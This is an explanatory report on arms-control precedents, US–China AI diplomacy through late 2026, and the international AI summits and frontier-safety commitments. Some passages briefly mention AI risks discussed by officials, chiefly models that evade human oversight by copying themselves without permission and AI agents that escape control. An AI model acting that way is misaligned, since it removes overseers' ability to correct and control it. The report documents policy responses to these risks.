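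Both governments also knew that missile defences were expensive and unreliable. Most likely, the scientists supplied the argument years before anyone in power wanted it, and cost and technical failure later gave the politicians a reason to use it. The scientists' contacts were useful again in the 1980s, after President Ronald Reagan proposed a space-based missile defence. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US Scientists Helped End the Cold War* describes studies in which Soviet scientists advised their government to rely on much cheaper countermeasures instead of copying the American programme.

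### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

Six weeks before the Moscow summit, the two governments signed a far more ambitious agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union at first insisted on treating biological and chemical weapons together, but dropped that position in March 1971, and by August the two governments had submitted identical drafts, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. The convention took effect in March 1975.

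The negotiators did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical company. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the programme, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that it had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a large military testing site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts the peak staff at between 25,000 and 32,000. The Soviet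 Union, and then Russia, violated the convention for nearly two decades, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

Other governments had clues but no right to investigate them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Raymond Zilinskas explains in a paper for the American National Defense University that firm evidence came from scientists and administrators who defected or who told their stories after the Soviet Union dissolved. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership had decided to build the biological weapons programme, so the leadership's motives remain partly obscure.

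Some people have blamed the Soviet violation of the convention on an American deception campaign that fed Moscow false information about US biological weapons work. If the campaign had convinced Soviet leaders that the Americans were cheating too, mistrust would explain the violation. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the campaign, though counterproductive, had not affected the decision to violate the convention. If he is right, the Soviet leaders were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and more reassurance from Washington would not have helped.

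The talks did not cause the American disarmament either, which came three years before the signing. The convention was more useful after the secret programme came to light. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, and the United States and Britain could press Russia for access to its laboratories on the ground that it had broken a treaty.

### The Obama–Xi understanding on commercial hacking, 2015

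On 25 September 2015, during a state visit to Washington, Xi agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial gain. Spying for national security remained acceptable, though the two can overlap, since stolen plans for a navigation system can help both an army and a manufacturer. The governments also set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline. Neither side gained the right to inspect the other, so American agencies and security firms had to judge compliance from what they found on victims' networks.

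The most detailed public count is in FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). The American security firm reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives monthly figures from the same research: more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016.

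Nearly half of that decline had happened by July 2015, two months before the presidents reached any agreement. The steepest part came next. Lawfare, a website on law and security, reads FireEye's chart as showing fewer than ten active intrusions a month from autumn 2015. FireEye thought that Chinese groups, whose intrusions were already declining, might have held back before the visit to avoid bad publicity.

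FireEye attributed the longer decline to several causes. Xi was centralising China's military hackers and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security firms had exposed Chinese operations, most famously in a 2013 report on an army unit that had spent years stealing from companies. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, and in the weeks before the visit newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. Some Obama officials took the decline as proof that pressure had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The summit may have given Beijing a deadline to respond and a chance to avoid sanctions by making a promise.

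FireEye's count covered only what its own products and investigators picked up, and hackers who had learned to hide better would look the same in its data as hackers who had stopped. The company called the remaining threat "less voluminous but more focused". After the agreement, 13 of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the spring of 2016, three groups broke into four firms in the semiconductor business, although FireEye did not see them take any data.

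The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security and accused China of breaking its 2015 commitment. China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a tariff war, so China had less goodwill to lose.

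### What separated the successes from the failures

What these talks achieved depended largely on how much a government could gain by cheating in secret and how soon the other side would notice.

| Agreement | Gain from secret cheating | Could the other side see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Almost none | At once | Lasted, with three upgrades |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Small | At once | Fewer incidents, with lapses |
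| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Uncertain | Yes, by satellite | Held for thirty years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Large | Rarely | Soviet violation for nearly two decades |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Large | Often, but late | Theft fell, then resumed |

The successes were also modest. Neither the hotline nor the naval agreement made either side give up a weapon, and they may have succeeded because they required little. The ABM Treaty did limit a weapon, but one that both sides already doubted.

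It also mattered who took part. The admirals who reviewed the naval agreement could order their own captains to stop, but the biological convention did not stop a secret branch of the Soviet state from carrying on with its work. Pedrozo raised a related objection to copying the naval agreement for China. He wrote that civilian agencies did most of the harassing of American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009, and that a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover them.

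Regular meetings help only if both sides want what the meetings are meant to achieve. Redden and Saunders found that American and Chinese forces already had adequate rules, including a 1998 consultation agreement, and that dangerous encounters continued because China wanted to discourage American surveillance near its coast. The Soviet navy accepted rules only once it was sending its own spy ships across the world. A weaker rival may therefore refuse an agreement that a more equal one would accept. Redden and Saunders thought in 2012 that Chinese attitudes might change over ten to fifteen years as China's navy grew.

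### Is AI too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to help?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued for an international AI agency on the scale of the one that inspects nuclear sites. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the main objection, which is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a policy built on the nuclear analogy would raise false hopes of controlling the spread of models and put too much emphasis on weapons at the expense of prosperity. Participants at a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on added that states developed nuclear technology and kept tight control of it, while private companies drive AI. AI is also much easier to copy. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce, but a trained model is a file, and anyone can already download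 the strongest Chinese ones. Inspectors therefore cannot count copies of a model the way they count missile silos.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. It expects China to use talks to slow its competitors while it catches up, and to break any agreement, as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union evaded nuclear arms control. The Soviet biological programme supports the fear of cheating, but the naval agreement counts against it, because the same government changed its conduct when American officers complained.

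People who defend the comparison tend to defend only part of it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published a chart of what the two technologies share, including catastrophic risk, civilian and military uses, arms races and the danger of miscalculation. But it also listed many differences, and concluded that today's policymakers can hope for only a fraction of their predecessors' success. The workshop participants often compared the two technologies, but still wanted new frameworks for AI.

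The difficulty of counting AI systems is mainly a problem for agreements that limit or ban something. The hotline and the naval rules did not require anyone to count weapons, and two governments could agree to warn each other about a malfunctioning AI system without knowing how many copies of it exist. For limits, the closest precedents are the agreements on biological weapons and commercial hacking. Both activities rely on skills and equipment with civilian uses, both are easy to hide, and both agreements failed to hold. Chips may be easier to track than models, since training a frontier model takes a great many of them in one place, but a limit on training would not affect models that people had already copied.

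Private ownership of AI is a problem even for an agreement that only requires warnings. A navy learns about a collision from its own captain, but a government may learn about an AI incident only if a company reports it. The American order of June 2026 on sharing new models is voluntary, so Washington could promise Beijing prompt warning of an accident and then learn of it too late to keep that promise.

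## What have the leaders of the United States and China agreed about AI?

The presidents of the United States and China have discussed AI at six meetings since November 2023. They have made few promises, and most of those were to hold more talks. The only rule about AI that both governments have put in writing is from 2024 and concerns nuclear weapons.

The table sorts the results by how far each had gone by early December 2026. For some, the only source is an official's spoken remarks. One or both governments published others, and the two sides then carried out a few of those. The two governments have issued no joint statement on AI, so "both published it" means each put the point in its own readout or fact sheet.

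| Meeting | Result on AI | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks on AI | Both published it; the Geneva meeting followed |
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Separate readouts; no second meeting |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both published it; no known action |
| Busan, October 2025 | AI as a field for cooperation | China published it |
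| Beijing, May 2026 | A new government dialogue on AI | China published it and American officials spoke of it; talks followed in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Another session of the dialogue by November | Both published it; unconfirmed |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both published it; apparently not yet running |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent spoke of it |
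| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump spoke of them |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI to remain under human control | China published it |

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

Biden and Xi met at Woodside on 15 November 2023, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between the two governments. China's foreign ministry listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. The leaders did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and out of the control of nuclear warheads, although the *South China Morning Post* had reported a few days before the meeting that they would.

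The Geneva meeting of May 2024 kept that promise but went no further. Yang Tao of the foreign ministry chaired it for China. According to *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, a report in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, his American counterparts were Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council. China-US Focus (2024) recorded no decisions, although both governments said they were glad to exchange views. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the idea of easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments made no progress that year. The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, as Geopolitechs reported at the time, but did not do so before Biden left office.

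At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments. Both governments also reported a vaguer agreement that the two countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way.

The nuclear promise covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so either military could still let AI sift radar signals, rank targets or advise the president, provided that a person gives the order. American officials had been asking for such a promise. In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department said that the United States, Britain and France had already committed to human control of nuclear weapons, and he urged China and Russia to do the same.

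At the Lima meeting, neither side gave up anything it was known to want. That makes the promise easier to believe, since no government gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war, but a poor guide to whether the two could agree on an issue that required concessions. Neither government has published a procedure for keeping the promise, and Trump took office two months after the meeting.

### Busan and Beijing, 2025–2026

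AI barely came up in the public accounts of Trump's first second-term meeting with Xi, where the two were settling a trade war, in Busan on 30 October 2025. In the Chinese readout, Xi named AI among the fields where the two countries could cooperate, along with illegal immigration, telecoms fraud and infectious disease. The White House fact sheet covered tariffs, minerals, fentanyl and farm goods. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about chips, but not about Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced line.

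AI was a separate agenda item at the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026. Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering a reporter's question about press accounts of the meeting, said the two presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to launch a government dialogue. He gave no date or subject for the dialogue and named no participants.

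A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the summit had brought AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". It also highlighted the phrase the presidents had adopted for the relationship as a whole, "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The two governments have tied most of their later promises on AI to that phrase, but they seem to mean different things by it.

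### New York and Washington, September 2026

The two sides did not meet until four months later, when Bessent, He Lifeng and Greer held the eighth round of trade talks in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, with AI as one item. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Xinhua's account, carried by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), ends with one short sentence on the subject.

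By Thursday, the day the presidents met, Beijing was describing the New York session in grander terms. A commerce ministry spokesman called it the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks had also been a first dialogue, so Beijing was in effect treating this as a new series, led by a different ministry. The commerce ministry named He and Bessent as the heads of the new dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The foreign ministry, which had run the Geneva talks and announced the new ones in May, now had a smaller role. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and who would attend, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the department responsible, according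 to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

On 26 September, both governments published accounts of the state visit. The White House, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", wrote that "the next exchange will occur by November 2026", and added that the two countries would set up a channel for "SI incidents". According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account lists the same dialogue, purpose and channel among eight points of agreement. Of the two countries' agreements on AI, only the Lima promise on nuclear weapons came closer to a common text.

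The two governments' accounts differ slightly. Beijing kept the ordinary word for AI, although The Korea Times reported that the presidents had agreed to use the American term. China's foreign ministry promised a "dialogue" in November, while the White House promised only an "exchange" by November, which could mean almost any conversation. Neither government defined an AI incident or named the office that would receive a warning.

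China also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communication, which officials have been working on since. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), said the one-page Chinese statement had little detail and the visit produced no major breakthrough. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the agency that the focus on working-level contacts might make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

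The presidents' remarks were warmer than the texts, at least in the Chinese account. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action*, report that Xi wanted the two countries to combine their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", which seems to be a complaint about export controls. He also called for human control over AI and joint work against its misuse. They report that Trump said AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it.

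Five days later, at an event in Washington, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The remark does not contradict the published agreement, which commits neither side to any rule. But it suggests that, in September at least, Trump was willing only to exchange views and warnings.

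### What each side wanted from the next session

The Chinese negotiators had run out of time in September and left the details for November. That is the explanation in Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social-media account that belongs to Chinese state television, and it quotes people close to the talks. It sets out three aims:

- a shared way of grading risks, beginning with what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control
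- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report
- a wider setting for the talks, in which other countries also have a voice

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he had earlier mentioned AI agents that escape control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, as subjects for the talks.

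The two lists overlap on incidents and loss of control, so a useful session was possible, but they differ on procedure. Beijing wanted to start with definitions and obligations, including some consequence for silence, while Bessent spoke of sharing good practices. China also wanted to include other countries, which fits its long-standing preference for the United Nations, but Bessent's speech did not address including them.

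### Did the November session take place?

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from a Taiwanese newspaper group, gave the date of the dialogue as 27 November. It described preparations under the trade mechanism, partly online and partly in person, to settle the agenda and participants. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in a Chinese business publication, appeared on 24 November with a caption that still placed the next dialogue in November. Abiri suggested that the round after it cover what developers must do before they release a system.

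By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session had taken place or been postponed, and no list of participants seems to have been published.

The delegations may have met privately, but Beijing was quick to publicise the New York session, and such a meeting would have let both governments announce a kept promise just before the Miami summit.

The session may also have slipped. The dialogue is part of the trade talks, and trade relations worsened in November. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The rule was the measure that most annoyed Beijing, and it put Bessent, who was in charge of the AI dialogue, in an awkward position. His own department had directed and written it with the National Security Council, according to Bloomberg's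 report in Mint.

A third possibility is that Washington regards the Shenzhen summit itself as the promised exchange. The Korea Times read the White House text that way in September, and Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The American wording is loose enough to allow this reading, but the Chinese wording fits it less well. A date of 27 November, eight days after the summit, also implies that officials were planning a separate exchange.

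A delay seems the most likely explanation, but eight days of silence is weak evidence. Either government could easily clarify this at Miami. If the session did lapse, the precedent is discouraging, because the Geneva channel also ended after one meeting, even though a second had been promised.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi talked for an afternoon at a state guesthouse in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of that year's APEC summit. Three accounts of what they agreed about AI came from different sources, and they differ in what they cover and how much they would require.

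Bessent gave the most specific account of the agreement. On 20 November, back in the United States, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let SI be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

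His formulas are not equivalent. Suppose a commander orders an attack on an airfield and sends several hundred drones, which then choose their own targets. This satisfies the last formula, because a person launched the operation. Whether the drones were "autonomous for major military actions" is debatable. The first formula, which covers any military decision, forbids the attack unless someone is involved in each choice of target. It might even cover the guns that warships of both navies can set to fire automatically at incoming missiles, which neither president probably meant to give up.

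Journalists noticed the gap straight away. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article on Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major or explained how the understanding would be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that without clear limits commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. If that happened, people would still be involved in every decision but would not really be making it.

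Nor is there a text to consult. The understanding appears in no written statement released after the talks, as VOA reported.

Trump spoke in even broader terms. After the summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Later, on the day of his "joint guardrails" remark, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) collects these statements. Trump had changed his position since 29 September, when he rejected working with Xi on AI at all. His statements leave unclear whether the guardrails would apply to companies, armies or both, and whether they include Bessent's military understanding. Trump worried about the cost to American business in both months, so any guardrail he would accept is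 likely to cost it little.

The Chinese readout is the only one of the three versions in writing. According to Global Times (2026), which drew on Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He had said much the same in Washington. The phrase covers every use of AI, civilian and military, so it does not settle anything about weapons. Centrum.cz notes that the foreign ministry's account contains no specific limit on military systems.

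The presidents more likely exchanged a general sentiment, which Bessent then made more definite for an American audience, than agreed to exactly what he described. If Xi did agree to it, Beijing may have chosen not to publish it because the ministry that writes the readouts has no authority over the armed forces. But Beijing did publish the Lima promise on nuclear weapons, so it can put a commitment on military AI in a readout when it wants to. If the presidents exchanged only a general sentiment, the Shenzhen understanding is much weaker than the Lima promise, though it covers more than nuclear weapons.

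American domestic policy provides little more guidance. Frudd reports that on 30 September, less than a week after Xi's visit to the White House, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement in warfare, but Congress has passed neither. The command could still keep people involved in major decisions, but its purpose is to have machines make more of the smaller ones.

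Asked how the United States could limit military AI with China and still win the race, Bessent told CNBC that these were "two very different" matters and that America "must stay ahead". His distinction holds for an order to start a war, because no one wants to give one by accident. It is less convincing for the many faster decisions made during a battle. Liao says the Chinese army wants AI so that it can act sooner than its adversaries, and requiring a person to approve each step would slow it down.

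### What each side means by "strategic stability"

Both governments now present their AI promises as part of a broader relationship of "strategic stability". In September the White House wrote that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Xinhua's report on the presidents' tea on 25 September, *China, US agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), also names respect, fairness and reciprocity. According to the Chinese account, the two sides later promised in Shenzhen an action plan for such a relationship and greater cooperation on AI and drug control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that pledge and also that the meeting brought no major breakthrough.

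Xi told Trump in September that the phrase meant "cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences, and promises of peace", Li and Zhao report. This definition covers the whole relationship between the two countries, including trade and technology, and Chinese commentators use the phrase just as broadly. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the Taiwan question "bears directly on strategic stability". In the same report, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization said that Washington should act to remove the friction that its new chip rules had caused.

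The White House has used the phrase without explaining it. In American nuclear strategy, the term has an older and much narrower meaning. It describes a condition in which neither side could gain by striking first in a crisis and neither feels it must build more weapons to be safe. Two countries have it when each is sure that enough of its missiles would survive an attack to destroy the attacker. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language digest of an article in the American journal of that name, traces the new phrase to this doctrine but finds that it now has a much broader meaning. According to the digest, the phrase has replaced "strategic competition", the organising idea of Trump's first administration and of Biden's. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of a constructive relationship "on the basis of balance and reciprocity", which sounds more like a trade goal than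 either definition.

Which AI issues concern strategic stability depends on how the term is defined. In the narrow sense, AI threatens strategic stability if it helps one side find the other's missiles and submarines, or if it hurries leaders into launching. This sense covers the Lima promise and Bessent's account of Shenzhen, but mostly excludes rules about who may rent time on an Nvidia chip.

Those rules matter a great deal to strategic stability in Xi's sense. A Chinese official could regard the order of 16 November as a breach of "moderate competition" and an arms sale to Taiwan as a failure to manage differences. Beijing would then feel justified in suspending the AI dialogue over an issue unrelated to AI. In July 2024 it similarly halted nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. An American official who took strategic stability in the narrow sense would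 see a suspension of the AI dialogue as China abandoning a safety measure over an unrelated dispute.

Beijing has a motive to make the action plan detailed, if the two sides write one. According to the digest, many Chinese specialists expect hostility to return once Trump leaves office, so Beijing wants arrangements that a later president might think worth keeping. An AI dialogue with a record of meetings and a working incident channel would be one. Chip controls are the most likely obstacle. Bessent kept them out of the AI talks in September, and the day after the Shenzhen summit he told CNBC that the restrictions on chips and remote access would stay.

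## What have the international AI summits achieved?

Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted an international AI summit since November 2023, and no government has taken on a binding obligation at any of them. The main results are a scientific report on the risks of AI, a set of government institutes that test models, and a pledge by companies to publish safety policies. Twelve of the twenty companies that signed had published a policy by December 2025.

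| Summit | Main text | Endorsed by | US | China | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | International AI Safety Report; first AI safety institute |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Company safety commitments; plan for a network of institutes |
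| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 to 61 countries | No | Yes | Platform for public-interest AI; observatory on AI's energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 86 to 89 countries | Yes | Yes | Voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capacity |

The ranges for Paris and New Delhi come from conflicting counts. ThePrint counted 58 countries at Paris and Climate Action counted 61. The published list of Paris signatories names Estonia twice and mixes states with organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. For New Delhi, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), published three days later, gives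 89 countries and the EU.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether accidental or deliberate. They were most worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration left each country to write its own policies and accepted that these might differ.

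At the same summit, ten countries, the EU and several leading AI companies went further and endorsed a separate text on working together to test new models, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among them. The same ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later. So from the start of the series, only some of the participants that agreed on the danger planned to act on it.

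Of the four summits, Seoul produced the most specific texts. In the Ministerial Statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers described two severe risks. A model could help people outside governments obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe unless the developer added safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

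China signed none of the Seoul texts but did not rule out taking part later, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Beijing may have objected to the forum more than to the content, since it prefers the United Nations.

The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets no thresholds and has only one short paragraph on safety, which praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments companies made there. Its priorities are wider access to AI, innovation, competition, jobs and the environment, and it covers only civilian AI. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. China signed the statement. The United States, three weeks into Trump's second term, refused, as did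 Britain, which had started the summit series.

The United States resumed endorsing summit declarations at New Delhi, and China also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls it a nonbinding agreement on inclusive, human-centric AI. It appeared a day later than expected. Britain endorsed it too, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

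Over the four summits, the United States and China have both signed only texts that require very little of them. In the Bletchley Declaration, the two governments did at least jointly acknowledge the danger from AI, though neither had to.

### The scientific report and the testing institutes

At Bletchley, Britain announced a "State of the Science" report, which later became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern machine learning, leads it. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition was due before Paris. The second edition appeared about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Singer and Munga (2026) describe it in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings,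 and the team publishes shorter updates between editions.

A report of this kind can correct false beliefs without any government having to trust another's word, and there is some evidence that Bengio's report has done so. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among AI policy specialists, held in July 2026 by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Participants thought that views of AI's risks were converging across international forums, partly because of Bengio's report and a newer one from the United Nations. Both reports identify gaps in how risks are measured and reduced before a system's release. But the participants were specialists describing the views of other specialists, and a government can accept the science and still decide to race its rivals.

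Britain also launched the first AI Safety Institute around the time of Bletchley, to test advanced models and research their safety. At Seoul, ten governments and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to link such institutes in a network that might share information about models, develop tests together and monitor AI incidents. China was not part of that declaration. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

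The institutes do useful work. CAISI, the American one, has had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. But its standing in Washington is weaker than those agreements suggest. Tanner and colleagues point out that the June 2026 executive order on early access to new models put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency in charge, and gave CAISI's parent body only a consultative role. If an institute in London or Tokyo shares a worrying test result with CAISI, it is therefore sharing it with an office that does not lead on the matter within the US government. Both the British and the American institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names.

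### From severe risks to investment

The titles of the summits changed with their agenda. Bletchley was a "Safety" summit, Paris an "Action" summit and New Delhi an "Impact" summit. At Seoul, before the Paris summit, governments had given innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety. The New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars, including training people, widening access to AI, economic growth, and secure and trusted systems.

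Critics see a retreat. Fortune found the week in New Delhi "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and reported that some people who had hoped for a real shift in global AI governance left with mixed feelings. Daily Sabah noted that the declaration contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments. The critics' strongest evidence is that the leaders' statement in Paris did not mention the thresholds, although ministers from 27 countries had said they wanted proposals ready for that summit.

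Defenders of the later summits think the early ones had the wrong priorities. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article in a newsletter for AI developers, welcomed a "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has made the case from poorer countries' perspective, warning in a speech against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. A government with no frontier developer to regulate can do little about thresholds, but it can help improve schools, electricity supply and access to computers.

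The division is mostly between governments and everyone else. Before the UN's first dialogue on AI in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and infrastructure, above every other aim. Most of the other groups ranked safety first. The respondents were not a random sample, but their answers help to explain why a summit of nearly ninety countries produced a text on development and why many researchers and campaigners were disappointed.

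Severe harm from AI probably would not stay in the countries that build the models. Someone could use a model to make a pathogen or attack a bank's software anywhere, and countries that buy AI from abroad would have had no part in testing it. Such harm is also harder to call theoretical now. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. Defenders of the broader agenda have a good argument for adding development, but not for stopping the work on thresholds.

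### Did companies keep the promises they made at Seoul?

Most summit promises are too vague to check. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are an exception, because they required companies to publish something by a certain date. Sixteen companies accepted them on 21 May 2024, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). Four more companies joined later.

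Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks from its most capable models, before the Paris summit of February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists what a framework must contain. The company must name thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, test how close its models are to them, and explain what safeguards it would add. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The commitments are voluntary, and no authority can punish a company that ignores them.

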